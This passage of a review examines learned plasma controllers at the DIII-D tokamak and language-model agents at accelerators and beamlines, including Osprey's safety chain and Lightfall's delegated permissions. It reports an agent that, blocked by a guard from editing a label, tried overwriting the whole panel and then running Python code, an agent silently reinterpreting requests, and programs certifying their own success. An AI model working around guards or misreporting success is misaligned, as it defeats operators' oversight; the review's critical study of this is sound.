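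Sorokin and colleagues tested the policy in two discharges, again with direct control of the coil power supplies. In discharge 205580, it moved the X-point sideways by 5 centimeters. In discharge 205576, it held a fixed shape, but the X-point was 6.9 centimeters off target, compared with 1.0 centimeter in the training simulator and 2.8 in an independent one. They suspect a constant offset in the real sensor readings. The standard reconstruction software may already correct for such an offset, in which case it would affect only the learned policy.

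The conventional controller was also more accurate in the independent simulator, with a shape error of 1.9 centimeters in the fixed-shape test, compared with 4.5 centimeters for the policy. The new policy's advantage is that it tolerates missing sensors, but it has shown this only for sensors that people had identified as unavailable before the discharge. Handling sensor failures during a discharge is future work.

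### Rotation and temperature control from past discharges

Physics simulators do not model the rotation profile reliably enough to train a controller. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (May 2026), Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues instead trained 25 neural networks on about 18,000 past DIII-D discharges and used them as a simulator. Each simulated discharge used one of the networks, so the controller had to work across all their slightly different predictions.

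The policy could change the beams' power and torque, the gas-valve voltage and the total microwave power. In discharge 203022, it took over at 1.5 seconds, after the plasma current finished ramping up. The target profile changed at 3 and 4.5 seconds. The policy responded in physically sensible ways, for example by adding gas when the target fell, but the rotation stayed offset from the target throughout.

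After the second change, rotation near the core jumped. The researchers checked whether a tearing instability or another known event could explain the jump, but found no clear cause. The rotation returned toward its target at about 5.2 seconds without help from the controller.

The same policy tracked its targets noticeably better in simulation, where it received smooth profiles calculated after a discharge instead of noisy real-time estimates. The simulation also didn't include actuator delays or the faults that the microwave sources and beams had during the experimental session.

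Sonker, Hu and colleagues addressed the difference in measurements in a follow-up published in November, *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (2026). They trained another network to convert the smooth profiles into realistic noisy ones, which they gave to the policy during training. They also gave the policy a summary of how the plasma had been evolving, because two plasmas can look alike at one moment and then behave differently.

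The two new policies controlled gas, microwave power, and beam power near the center and farther out. Each ran in one discharge and took over at 1.5 seconds. In discharge 206591, the typical rotation error was 27 kilometers per second, about 20% of the average target. In discharge 206589, the electron temperature was already rising fast at the handover. The temperature error was 0.72 kiloelectronvolts, about 52% of the average target, and the plasma was too hot on average. The team reports no comparison discharge with another controller, so the tests do not show whether the new training method improved control on the real machine.

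### Oversight of a pulse that lasts seconds

Before a discharge, people choose a learned controller's actuators, limits, targets and start time, and check that the machine matches the simulated one. For the Next Step Fusion policies, this check includes the panel that connects coils to power supplies, because its wiring can change between discharges and each 2025 policy works with only one arrangement. People also have to inspect the sensors and list the broken ones.

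Researchers can test parts of this system in advance. Sorokin and colleagues used a simulator that connects to the actual plasma control system, so the policy issued its commands through the same software as in a real discharge. PACMAN lets engineers replace the edge-burst predictor's output with an artificial signal. They can then check, without waiting for a real alarm, whether the controller that receives the signal responds correctly.

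Checks during the discharge are automatic. In discharge 193277, the prediction model could have warned of the disruption 300 milliseconds ahead. After allowing for reaction time, an operator would have had about a tenth of a second to understand the problem and choose a response. Planning in software can also be too slow. Sonker and colleagues tested a method that simulates many possible actions before choosing one. Its best version took 42 milliseconds per decision, more than twice the 20-millisecond control cycle. Their policy took 0.29 milliseconds.

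After a discharge, PACMAN's error flags show the control room which inputs failed, so staff can fix them before the next one. To study why a model made its predictions, Farre-Kaga and colleagues calculated how much each measured profile contributed to the predicted risk of tearing. They found that temperature in the core and the shape of the rotation profile mattered most. However, they analyzed a simplified model that used only plasma profiles. The model that ran during the experiment also used other inputs, such as heating power, so the analysis does not fully explain its predictions.

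*A general extractor for coherent patterns across time-frequency measurements* (2026) applies a new method to discharge 199607, one of the three in which the microwave controller avoided tearing. The method detects renewed tearing activity at 3.4 seconds, after the initial suppression, that the first account missed. This activity may be a warning sign, but it does not necessarily mean that the control failed, because the method detects fluctuations that may never grow into a damaging instability.

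### What a few discharges can establish

A simple calculation shows how little a short run of successes proves. Suppose every discharge has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others. The probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the three discharges in which the microwave controller prevented tearing, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 63%. Eleven discharges without tearing would lower this limit to 24%, and showing a failure rate below 1% would take about 300. The nine correct predictions out of 11 are compatible with a true success rate from about 48% to 98%. These ranges may be too narrow, because discharges from one session share similar conditions and are not fully independent.

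Seo and colleagues argue that their results deserve more weight than the number of discharges alone would give them, because their policy made many decisions in each discharge as the plasma changed. In an ordinary experiment, the settings stay fixed and each discharge is a single data point. The argument is good when judging how well a controller responds to changing conditions, but much weaker when judging how well it avoids disruptions, since each discharge can disrupt only once and every decision depends on the ones before it. Two of the four controlled discharges they describe in detail disrupted.

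The shape-control statistics have a similar limitation. Subbotin and colleagues calculated the control errors from 11 discharges, using only the last 100 milliseconds of control in each to exclude transients. This is a reasonable way to measure steady accuracy, but it covers only about one second of plasma in total and leaves out the handover, when a new controller might be most likely to cause trouble.

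Simulation can provide far more trials. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, tested a policy on 1,024 simulated start-ups of EAST, a Chinese tokamak. The policy formed the desired X-point configuration in 86% of them and kept it to the end in 58%. For the highest range of target currents, it kept the configuration to the end in only 28%, possibly because some of those targets were not achievable without extra heating. Mapping failures this way on a real machine would take years of experiments. But the map's accuracy depends on the simulator's, and the 6.9-centimeter X-point error at DIII-D appeared in neither of the two simulators that Sorokin and colleagues used.

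Sonker and colleagues describe their two November profile-control discharges as demonstrations and say that establishing performance statistically would require broader testing. Seo and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. The experiments show that these policies can run in real time, use live measurements and influence the plasma in the intended direction.

### Larger machines

The tearing-avoidance session at DIII-D continued after discharge 193277 disrupted, and the team learned from the failure. Seo and colleagues warn that even a few disruptions could irreversibly damage ITER's plasma-facing components. ITER is designed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power for more than 300 seconds at a time, so its controllers would also have to work far longer than any policy tested at DIII-D.

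Learned controllers in a future pilot plant may also have less information to work with. *A Community Plan for Fusion Energy and Discovery Plasma Sciences* (2020), a plan for US fusion research, expects such a plant to have only a limited set of diagnostics because many instruments would have difficulty surviving in a nuclear environment. The policy for missing magnetic sensors is a step toward control with fewer diagnostics. The profile controllers are further from that goal because they need real-time estimates of temperature or rotation, which depend on several instruments.

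Seo and colleagues checked that ITER's coils could produce scaled-up versions of the plasma shapes their policy used. This check shows that the commands are feasible but not that the policy would keep the plasma stable. They expect ITER to need new policies for its own, less flexible sensors and actuators.

Subbotin and colleagues suggest that power plants may be easier in one respect, because they would operate in a much narrower range of conditions than research machines. Developers could train a policy for that range and treat anything outside it as a failure that activates machine protection. The plant would need an independent way to detect when the plasma leaves the range, because poor control alone might not reveal this in time. At DIII-D, one of their policies kept working, though less accurately, with far more heating than in its training data.

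Training a controller for a new machine is also difficult. Sonker and colleagues relied on data from more than a decade of DIII-D operation, and even those data became less representative as engineers upgraded the tokamak. A new reactor would have no such archive, and its operators could not risk the many disruptions needed to build one. Subbotin and colleagues' approach needs no archive of that size, but they say that power plants will require much better simulators that are accurate yet fast enough for training.

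## A language-model agent in the Advanced Light Source control room

The Accelerator Assistant, a language-model agent at the Advanced Light Source (ALS) in Berkeley, can write a new program for every request, whereas the learned controllers at DIII-D choose among a fixed set of commands. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that the agent planned, programmed and ran from a single message.

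The assistant runs on Osprey, a framework from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that connects language-model agents to control systems. Seven US accelerator facilities had deployed it by May 2026. Accelerator researchers agree that people should approve an agent's commands for now, but disagree about whether that should remain the goal.

### From a request to a plot

The request was about undulators, magnet arrays that make the circulating electrons emit X-rays for a beamline. The gap between an undulator's rows of magnets determines what X-rays the beamline gets, but changing it also affects the electron beam that all the other beamlines share. The user asked whether the electron beam's vertical size depends only on the gap or also on whether the gap is closing or opening, a dependence called hysteresis.

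In one message, the user asked the assistant to look up the largest and smallest gap of every undulator over the last three days, then write a script to move each undulator from its largest gap to its smallest and back, sampling the range at 30 points. At each point, the script had to wait five seconds for the magnets to settle and then measure the beam size five times in one second. After the scan, it had to plot the results. Tasks like this need a custom script, but they come up too rarely for anyone to have written one in advance.

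The assistant first reduced the message to a short task description and selected the tools it needed. Before using any of them, it wrote a complete plan listing each step and its inputs. People can inspect and change this plan. A small, fast language model turned "last three days" into exact dates.

Next, the assistant had to find the right process variables. The ALS has 230,000 of them, and their names don't match everyday phrases such as "ID gap". The assistant searched a database of about 10,000 important ones, exported from software that the ALS already used to describe its accelerator. It could explore the database only through a small set of lookup functions, so people can check how it arrived at each name. Searching this database was easier than searching all 230,000 variables, but the assistant can't find a variable that nobody has included.

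With the channels and dates settled, the assistant retrieved the archived data and wrote three Python programs: one to calculate the range of gaps, one to run the sweep, and one to draw the plots. For each program, it called the language model three times: once to outline the program, once to specify the expected results, and once to write the shortest code that would produce them. Hellert and colleagues found that asking for the code in a single call was less reliable and tended to produce overcomplicated programs.

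Only the sweep changed anything on the machine. The ALS runs analysis programs in a read-only mode and requires an operator's approval for all write access. The assistant plans and programs experiments on its own, but an operator must approve moving the magnets, so Berkeley Lab's description of it as capable of "autonomously conducting multi-stage physics experiments" is only partly true.

If the script stopped at 30 points in each direction for about six seconds each, each undulator took about six minutes plus the time to move the magnets. The whole measurement took about an hour. The plots showed no significant hysteresis, as the researchers expected, so the experiment was a good test of the assistant but not a discovery.

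The request limited the risk by keeping each undulator within a range of gaps it had used in the previous three days. The handover was also simple, because a person started the task and it ended with the plots. But the paper does not explain where the undulators would have ended up if the operator had stopped the scan halfway.

### What the hundredfold saving measures

Hellert and colleagues report that the assistant cut preparation time by two orders of magnitude. They estimated this by comparing the few minutes it needed with the "several hours" an expert would typically spend writing and debugging the script by hand, but they did not time an expert on the same task. The reduction would be a factor of 100 if five hours became three minutes, but only 36 if three hours became five minutes.

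The measurement takes about an hour either way, so the total time would fall from perhaps six hours to just over one. That is still a large saving, mostly of an expert's time. Hellert and colleagues do not say whether the few minutes include the operator's review of the script. They describe only this one experiment in detail and give no success rate for other requests, so the hundredfold figure doesn't show how often the assistant's scripts work.

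Later summaries broaden the claim. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's page *AI-boosted particle accelerator operations & design* credits Osprey with making operator queries and responses more than 100 times faster for "key activities", but doesn't specify the activities or the baseline.

### The safety chain

In *Status of Osprey*, Hellert, Martino and colleagues describe the checks between a request and the hardware. Suppose the agent has written a script that sets one undulator's gap to 20 millimeters, within the 15 to 40 millimeters the facility allows for that undulator.

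At this point the language model has only produced text. It can't execute the line, so nothing happens unless other software runs the script.

Osprey then checks the code for risky patterns using static analysis, which examines a program without running it. Osprey blocks obviously unsafe code before a person has to read it.

An operator inspects the proposed action next, and can approve, modify or reject it.

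After approval, Osprey checks the command against a list of permitted channels and each channel's limits, which come from the facility's safety database. If the undulator is not on the list, or the script asks for 2 millimeters instead of 20, Osprey refuses the command. The drive limits in EPICS would instead raise the 2 to 15 and run the command. According to *Safety Architectures for Agentic AI in High-Stakes Accelerator Control* (Hellert, 2026), this stage also limits how quickly commands can follow each other.

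Finally, the command runs in a container, an isolated software environment with a restricted connection to the control system. The agent never has direct access to the accelerator's control network.

All these checks are software, and they come before the facility's own EPICS limits and machine protection. Osprey logs the agent's interactions, its operations on the control system and any errors. At the ALS, each run also saves its code, results and figures, so another physicist can repeat the analysis.

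Hellert, Martino and colleagues write that no single misconfiguration can give the agent direct access to the machine. This is a claim about the design, and the paper reports no test in which someone tried to bypass the checks.

### Where the chain depends on people

The approval step is the only one that needs a person's attention while the agent is working, and the only one where someone can judge whether a command makes sense. If the agent confuses two undulators and tries to move the wrong one to 20 millimeters, every automatic check passes, because the code contains no risky pattern, the channel is on the whitelist and the value is within its limits. The limits for each channel also can't catch settings that are acceptable individually but harmful together, like those that tripped the PSI cyclotron during its random resets.

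The automatic checks also depend on people, who must decide beforehand which channels belong on the whitelist, set their limits, and update both when the machine changes.

A facility can configure whether Osprey asks for approval. *Human Approval*, a documentation page for an older version, describes three modes for Python code. A facility can require approval for all code, only for code that writes to the control system, or for none, which the page reserves for development. In the second mode, Osprey searches the code for known write commands to decide whether to ask. This search could miss a write in an unfamiliar form. Osprey's documentation also describes separate read-only and write-enabled environments, so the missed write should still fail if the facility has set up the read-only environment correctly.

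When Osprey requests approval for direct writes, it shows the operator the channels and new values, the purpose of the step and a list of safety concerns. A script is harder to review because the operator has to work out from the code what moves it will make, and approving a program like the undulator sweep means approving dozens of moves per device at once.

The agent can also change the task before the operator sees it. *HEPLocalAgent 1.0* (2026) tests an agent that sets up particle collision simulations from plain-language requests. The researchers gave it 96 requests that it should have stopped, for example because they contained contradictions, invalid particles or instructions to run arbitrary code. It stopped 39, and the other 57 reached the approval stage in a modified form, often because the agent had silently dropped or reinterpreted part of the request.

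None of the unsafe code that the researchers tested reached the approval stage, so in one sense the agent made the requests safer. But an approver who checked only whether the proposed simulation was valid could have approved something other than what the user wanted. An accelerator operator would similarly have to compare the plan with the original request, as well as check that the values are safe. The comparison is easier when the operator wrote the request.

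People may also approve requests out of habit. According to the newsletter Next Gen Operator's *calibrated approval*, the AI company Anthropic found that users approve 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been fine. The papers on the ALS experiment and on Osprey's current version don't report how often accelerator operators approved, changed or rejected commands.

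Asking for approval less often can make it more meaningful. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a trapped-ion laboratory where an agent may write any program. A software gate determines what the program would do to the hardware and authorizes it on that basis. The operator approves only the few actions with irreversible consequences, such as turning off the radio-frequency field that traps the ions, which would lose them all.

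This division works well where only a few actions do lasting harm and engineers can list them in advance. At the ALS, the list would be much longer because a single wrong magnet setting can interrupt dozens of experiments. The agent in the ion-trap laboratory also needed an operator to suggest a different approach when its attempts at optimization stalled.

### Why the agent is replaceable

Osprey originally had its own software for interpreting requests, selecting tools and planning. In the 2026 version, the developers replaced that software with an external general-purpose coding agent, currently Claude Code. A facility can choose among language models from more than ten providers by changing one setting.

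The main reason is that significant new versions of coding agents appear within weeks, according to *Status of Osprey*, and a small team at an accelerator can't keep up by maintaining its own. The facility's channel names, safety limits and procedures change far more slowly, and no outside supplier provides them. The facility therefore keeps control of the operator's screen, the safety chain, the tools the agent may call, and the connectors that translate its requests for EPICS or another control system.

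This arrangement also improves safety because the whitelist and limits apply to any agent, just as machine protection acts regardless of who sent a command. A supplier's update may make the agent more capable or more error-prone, but it doesn't add magnets to the whitelist.

But changing the agent can still affect safety. A new model may misread requests in new ways or write code that is harder to review, and both make the approval step less reliable. A facility would therefore need to repeat its tests after each change, which is a burden if changes come every few weeks. The coding agent also gives the language model access to tools and controls execution, so the facility has to make sure that the agent can act on the model's text only through the safety chain. The ALS runs several containers in parallel with different access rights, so that one installation can give users different permissions.

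### Deployments at other accelerators

The seven facilities adopted Osprey through the Multi-Office Accelerator Team, a Department of Energy project. *Agentic AI as a Middle Layer for Accelerator Control* (Hellert, Carpenter and colleagues, 2026) names six sites: the ALS and the BELLA laser accelerator in Berkeley, the Advanced Photon Source (APS) near Chicago, SLAC, the Spallation Neutron Source at Oak Ridge, and CEBAF at Jefferson Lab. Fermilab is probably the seventh. Oak Ridge National Laboratory puts the number at eight. These counts don't distinguish facilities where the agent only searches logbooks from those where it can change the machine.

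At LCLS, the X-ray laser at SLAC, someone asked Osprey in ordinary language to tune the machine. The agent set up an optimization routine with Xopt and Badger, existing tools for accelerator tuning. It used the performance of earlier runs to choose the algorithm, the settings to vary, their ranges and the goal. The routine "substantially" increased the intensity of the X-ray pulses in live operation, though *Status of Osprey* gives no figures. Configuring one such run by hand can take an operator up to 15 minutes.

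Here the agent configured an optimizer, which then did the tuning. This is probably safer than having a language model choose each magnet setting, because engineers can test the optimizer separately. But the agent also chose the ranges, whereas at PSI, SuperKEKB and LANSCE people chose narrow ranges, which were an important protection against a bad trial. An operator at LCLS who approves a routine should therefore check its ranges as carefully as its goal.

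At Fermilab, Osprey helped troubleshoot a problem. It found an explanation in the laboratory's historical records, then compared it with logbook entries, the parameter database and live readings. Within minutes it found that the explanation didn't match the machine's actual configuration, which Fermilab's experts confirmed. The task didn't require changing any settings, and it suits a control system with more than 500,000 devices, setpoints and readings. It is also close to what Fermilab planned, since Miceli and colleagues recommend language models for finding information, writing code and routine analysis.

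*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of the APS in September. Most of the Osprey deployment there is read-only. In one case, the agent searched two years of archived data for dropouts in the units that measure the beam's position and identified the worst units for repair. After an expert checked the procedure, the team saved it so others could repeat it with a single request.

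In another case, the agent looked for the cause of a 60 Hz beam motion. It configured and triggered a fast recording of the magnet power supplies, then searched the data for that frequency. It found a pattern common to one family of magnets, and it also found one power supply with a much stronger signal than the rest. The APS has scheduled that supply for inspection, which will show whether the agent found a real fault.

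When the agent changes settings at the APS, it uses a few measurement procedures. For example, it can run an existing scan that measures the quality of the beam in the injector. It chooses the configuration and starts the scan, but doesn't write the scan's logic. Osprey would allow it to write its own control programs, as the ALS allowed for the undulator sweep, but Du and colleagues consider existing routines more robust where they are available.

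They also point out that Osprey doesn't resolve conflicts between agents that try to control the same equipment, a gap that more autonomy would make worse. PACMAN at DIII-D at least blocks conflicting requests. The APS accelerator has a single control system with a few million channels, and every beamline depends on it. Many beamlines use a queue to ensure that only one program operates the instrument at a time, but the accelerator has no such queue. This has had little practical effect at the APS so far because the agents have so little write access.

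SLAC researchers went further in July 2026, when Gonzalez-Aguilera, Ye and colleagues presented an autonomous startup of an accelerator's injector. An AI agent combined separate automated tasks, such as aligning the laser, steering the beam and reducing its energy spread. The researchers report that the automation produced the desired beam quality, but their abstract doesn't include the number of attempts or details of what operators had to approve.

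None of these accounts reports an accident, an interruption caused by an agent, or a harmful command that an operator caught. This is weak evidence of safety because most of them are conference papers and abstracts by the people who build or deploy the systems, and they describe selected successes without giving the total number of requests. The read-only tasks could not have interrupted the beam anyway.

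Failures are easier to find in simulation. *Autonomous discovery of accelerator commissioning algorithms* (2026) describes agents that wrote programs for bringing an accelerator into operation. In an early version of the test, a program could in effect certify its own success, so poor beams that lasted only one turn were counted as captured for 500 turns. An early version also gave the programs the simulated machine's true alignment errors, which operators of a real machine would not know. The researchers describe the results as valid solutions to a badly specified problem. They stopped giving the programs the alignment errors and had independent software decide whether the beam had been captured.

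On a real accelerator, static analysis and channel limits would not catch this kind of failure, because the program meets the stated goal without achieving the intended one and does nothing forbidden. The independent check is a good remedy, but it depends on someone thinking to include it.

### The case for keeping people in charge

In January 2026, 100 people from eight US Department of Energy facilities and two allied ones met in Berkeley to discuss language-model agents. In *Agentic AI for User Facilities*, Hellert, Abramov and colleagues (2026) report a consensus in favor of a "co-pilot" model, in which an agent has read-only access by default and a person approves any write. A read-only agent can still be useful immediately, because operators spend much of their time finding the right channels, logs and procedures.

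The participants had several reasons for caution. Large accelerators are expensive, so mistakes are costly, and because each one is unique, experience from one doesn't transfer easily to another. Language models can also state false information confidently. If a facility gave an agent too much authority too early, a single high-profile failure could destroy trust in agents, including the useful read-only ones, and delay the technology.

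The workshop report names the loss of operators' skills as the most critical structural risk. If an automated system does a task for years, operators get out of practice, and recovery is slower and riskier when the system fails. Staff turnover, which reaches 20% a year at some facilities, makes this worse. The report recommends treating manual competence as an operational requirement, with training and periodic drills.

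Skill loss is a plausible concern, but the report gives no measurements of it at accelerators. The concern also applies to the co-pilot model, in which a person must approve each command and remains responsible for it. An operator who no longer writes scan scripts will probably get worse at spotting errors in them, so the approval step could weaken gradually without any change to the software.

The participants also wanted benefits of around a factor of ten to justify the cost of adopting agents. One of their examples is mirror alignment at Diamond Light Source in Britain, where Bayesian optimization reduced a day's work to about ten minutes. This threshold could push facilities toward more autonomy, because an agent saves less time when a person has to approve every step.

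### The case for agents as the main operators

Tennant (2026), in *Toward a Fully Autonomous, AI-Native Particle Accelerator*, argues that AI agents should be the primary operators of future accelerators. Agents would tune the machine, diagnose faults and recover from them, while people would set priorities, supervise, and make the final decision in safety-critical cases. Tennant works at Jefferson Lab and also co-wrote the workshop report.

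The main argument is that accelerators are becoming too complex for their operators to manage. They have thousands of interdependent components and up to millions of sensor channels, and people can't watch them all or respond as fast as a machine. Tennant expects agents to catch small warning signs, such as a magnet slowly warming while the beam drifts, and to fix many problems at night before anyone could reach the site. The expected benefits are less downtime and lower operating costs.

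Reports from LCLS support part of this argument. Poitevin (2026) finds that manual setup is becoming harder to sustain as the laboratory upgrades the machine. Reed (2026), in *AI-assisted FEL tuning for attosecond pulse generation*, describes a mode for very short X-ray pulses that is so sensitive to drift that operators struggle to reproduce a good setup even from one minute to the next, which delays experiments. But both reports show a need for better automation, which an optimizer or conventional feedback system might also meet.

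Tennant also argues that adding agents to existing machines will never work as well as designing machines for them. Engineers could place sensors where an agent needs them to locate a fault, and install spare modules so that it can work around a failure. AI would help with the design, using reliability data from many laboratories. Some of this is much harder than changing software. Tennant acknowledges that replacing a superconducting magnet can mean opening the vacuum system, warming up cryogenic equipment and realigning components with great precision.

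The proposal keeps several of the safeguards the workshop favored. Machine protection and software interlocks would remain in force, and the system would log the reason for every adjustment. If an agent crashed or became uncertain, conventional algorithms would take over again or the machine would go into safe standby. As a model, Tennant cites Osprey's practice of writing a complete plan for review.

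Tennant also expects a gradual transition. Agents would assist operators for the next two to five years and take on more complex tasks under supervision over five to ten, with fully autonomous facilities coming after more than ten years. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the long-term role of human approval. Tennant treats it as a stage on the way to autonomy, while the workshop report holds that facilities should actively preserve both human approval and manual skills.

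The fallback is the hardest part of Tennant's proposal to assess. Conventional algorithms can take over routine control, but they can't diagnose a fault that nobody has seen before. Today an experienced operator would diagnose it. At a facility where agents had run the machine from the beginning, operators might never have gained that experience, so they might not have the skill that drills are meant to preserve.

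### Evidence that could settle the question

Approval records would be the easiest evidence to collect, because Osprey already logs the agent's interactions. If operators often catch serious mistakes, the approval step is worth the time. A very low rejection rate could mean either that the agent is reliable or that operators have stopped checking carefully. Facilities could tell which by planting errors in simulated tasks, such as a script that moves the wrong undulator, and counting how many the operators find.

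Agents could also propose actions without carrying them out while operators run the machine as usual. Tennant recommends validating agents against operators' decisions, especially early on. For everyday tuning, this comparison could show fairly quickly whether an agent does as well as a person. It would be less useful for rare faults, which are the strongest reason to keep experienced operators.

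Even for routine work, a facility would need about 300 tasks without a beam interruption to show with 95% confidence that the interruption rate is below 1%, by the same calculation as for the DIII-D discharges. At the ALS, a 1% rate would still interrupt every beamline once per hundred tasks. In *Osprey*, Hellert (2026) argues for dedicated test facilities because working machines offer little time for development and the risks there are high. A test accelerator would let researchers cause faults on purpose and compare how well agents and operators recover.

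Facilities can measure skill loss too. Before adopting the agent, they could time how long operators take to find a channel, write a scan or recover from a fault, then repeat the test every year in a drill with the agent switched off. If the times stay the same, the workshop's main objection becomes weaker. If they get longer, operators would have to practice more often, or the facility would have to show that the agent prevents enough downtime to make up for the slower recoveries when it fails.

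## Beamline and coating agents with limited permissions

The Accelerator Assistant moved undulators on the ring shared by all the beamlines at the Advanced Light Source (ALS). On a single beamline, a mistake usually affects only one experiment, but the people running it are often visitors with unfamiliar samples. Two systems from 2026 limit an agent's permissions in different ways. Lightfall, a control platform for beamlines, gives its agent the permissions of whoever has logged in. A laboratory in China that makes X-ray mirrors has its agent write recipes in the coating machine's language, and blocks direct commands to the hardware.

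### Visitors, samples and night shifts

A beamline carries X-rays from the ring to a sample. Mirrors focus the beam, a monochromator selects a wavelength, and slits trim the edges. *A General Bayesian Algorithm for the Autonomous Alignment of Beamlines* (2024) describes an ALS beamline that staff align with four settings: the tilt and bend of a mirror, and the angle and height of the monochromator. Three of these settings change the height of the beam, so correcting one can push the beam into the slits. A wrong move can spoil a measurement, ruin a sample or drive a stage into a detector, but it doesn't normally disturb neighboring experiments.

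Outside scientists book a beamline for a limited time, often a few days or less, so they can lose much of their visit to one bad night. They also bring their own samples. The Advanced Photon Source (2025) has hazard categories for radioactive samples, human tissue, hydrogen and loose nanomaterials, among others. The Advanced Light Source's *User Responsibilities* requires visitors to declare every chemical and its hazards, and to get approval before they bring any material. Such forms deal mainly with danger to people and don't necessarily show how much X-ray exposure a sample can survive. Hellert and colleagues note in their Berkeley workshop report that visitors in nanoscience, biology and chemistry bring samples with unknown histories.

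Experiments continue at night, when few staff are around. On one beamline at the Australian Synchrotron, staff are on site from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays. After that, users call the control room, which can reach a beamline scientist until 10 p.m. For another beamline there, *During your experiment at PD* tells night-shift users to attend the safety induction at the start of the experiment, because staff can't give one after hours. Diamond Light Source recommends at least two people per shift on one of its beamlines, but allows someone to work alone if the hall coordinators know.

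Hellert and colleagues list operation by minimally trained visitors outside working hours as a key safety risk. An agent that requests approval at night may therefore get it from someone who learned to use the beamline that week.

### Diamond's ten-minute mirror optimization

Some beamline automation avoids this problem by doing only one job. Diamond uses Bayesian optimization to shape bimorph mirrors, which bend when the voltages on their piezoelectric actuators change. *I22* (2019) describes two of these mirrors on one Diamond beamline, the longer measuring 90 centimeters. Adjusting the voltage on each electrode corrects waviness left by polishing and sharpens the focus. Hellert and colleagues cite this mirror optimization as cutting a day's work to about ten minutes.

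An optimizer of this kind chooses from a small set of voltages and has a clear goal, so a bad trial will usually just blur the beam. The workshop report gives no details of the mirrors or the number of trials, and the saving must depend on the hardware. The mirrors at I22 respond to a new voltage within seconds, but an imperfectly mounted one can take 10 to 15 minutes to settle, which is too long for a ten-minute optimization to complete even one trial.

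The Advanced Light Source's *Autonomous beamlines harnessing bayesian optimization to revolutionize accelerator science* reports a similar case, in which software beat a manual alignment in five minutes and doubled the beam's intensity.

Diamond also plans to automate a whole beamline. *Running an ultra-high throughput MX beamline entirely through Bluesky* (Silvester, 2025) describes K04, which is meant to measure 10,000 samples a day unattended. That is one every 8.6 seconds, too fast for anyone to approve each measurement. Bluesky is open-source software for running experiments. Lightfall also builds on it, but lets a language model choose which measurement procedure to run.

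### Lightfall's agent acts as the person logged in

Lightfall has been in testing since early 2026 at COSMIC-Scattering, an ALS station where researchers record series of scattered X-ray images to study how materials change over time. When someone logs in, an identity service issues a token, a digital credential that carries the person's permissions. The agent, which used the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, works through the same software interface as the on-screen buttons. The interface checks the token to determine which tools the agent can use.

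In a staff session, the agent can set devices directly and abort a scan, but in a visitor's session it can do neither. This is close to the Berkeley workshop's recommendation to treat an agent as a user with delegated rights instead of giving it special privileges. The facility has already decided what each person may do, so it doesn't need a second set of permissions for software.

However, the agent gets a user's permissions without the user's training. According to the Advanced Light Source's *Safety at the ALS*, users train with beamline scientists before they may work independently. The agent can also do the most in a staff session, where it can issue commands that the facility trusts staff to use with judgment. Withholding the abort command from a visitor's agent could be unhelpful at night, when the visitor may urgently need to stop a scan. Pandolfi and colleagues don't specify which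 of the pause, stop and abort buttons on the screen a visitor can use.

The workshop also wanted delegated rights to expire when the booking ends. In Lightfall they last for a login session, and the paper does not mention linking them to the booking.

A scientist can also connect an agent that runs on their own laptop, such as Claude Code. After the scientist approves the connection, Lightfall passes their session tokens to the agent. The approval lasts for the rest of the session, which can be hours, and during that time the agent has the same permissions, confirmation prompts and logging as the built-in one.

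### One scan, from request to logbook

On 19 May 2026, a scientist asked the agent for an autonomous scan of the current in a detector diode. The scan was to move two motors, one that rotates the detector and one that shifts it, each over a range from 0 to 5. The scientist left all other settings at their defaults.

The agent first located Tsuchinoko, a separate program that picks measurement points using a Gaussian process, the kind of model the PSI optimizer used. It sent Tsuchinoko the detector's name and the two ranges, then started an existing scan procedure at the beamline. It also gave the scientist a summary of the motors, the detector and the defaults it had adopted.

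Tsuchinoko spread the first ten points across the range and then used its model to choose the rest. Bluesky carried out each measurement. Bluesky's commands reach the motors through a standard device layer and EPICS, so the agent never writes to EPICS directly. At the end, the logbook held the run's data catalog identifier and a full record of the agent's tool calls. Lightfall logs every call with its parameters and the name of the logged-in user.

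By default, Tsuchinoko measures wherever its model is most uncertain. This suits a survey of the whole range, but a scientist looking for the signal's peak would have got a valid scan that wasted time. Lightfall has better procedures for finding a peak, including one that sweeps past it and then rescans a narrower range. Pandolfi and colleagues consider it a strength that the agent can choose among these procedures from a plain description of the goal. If the agent misunderstands the goal, the permission checks won't catch the mistake, but the summary gives the scientist a chance to notice it.

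### Outside the safety systems

Lightfall's agent needs the user's approval to move a motor farther than a set distance or to abort and reset a scan, but Pandolfi and colleagues write that the agent and its tools are "not part of the equipment- or personnel-safety envelope". They leave protection to lower layers, in which device controllers enforce motion limits and check commands, and independent hardware systems control radiation and access to the enclosures. These layers block unsafe commands whether they come from a person, a language model or another program. Lightfall's own controls are meant to reduce mistakes and record who did what.

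This division is sensible because a facility can keep people away from X-rays without having to prove that a language model is reliable. Nobody should loosen a motor limit because Lightfall has a confirmation step. But the lower layers can block only what someone has defined as unsafe. If a visitor mounts a sample holder that is taller than usual, a move within the stage's normal limits could push the holder into the detector, unless someone has changed the limits for that experiment.

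Pandolfi and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no tested policy for when the agent may act unattended and when it should ask for help. They are working on tests with adversarial requests.

A session in May shows why such tests matter. Lightfall's agent can also write new control panels, and a scientist asked it for one to transfer samples between two vacuum chambers. The agent had to match the scientist's names for the motors to the names in the system. It flagged one match as uncertain but got another wrong without flagging it. The scientist corrected both. If the unflagged error had remained, someone pressing the button for one motor would have moved a different one, and the permission checks would have allowed it.

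Later in the session, a guard stopped the agent from editing a label. The agent then tried to overwrite the whole panel, and after that to run Python code. It asked the user what to do only after guards had blocked these attempts too. Pandolfi and colleagues consider this a protective denial rather than a model failure. The guards worked, but they had to cover every tool that could make the same change, because the agent did not treat the first refusal as final.

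### A coating agent limited to recipes

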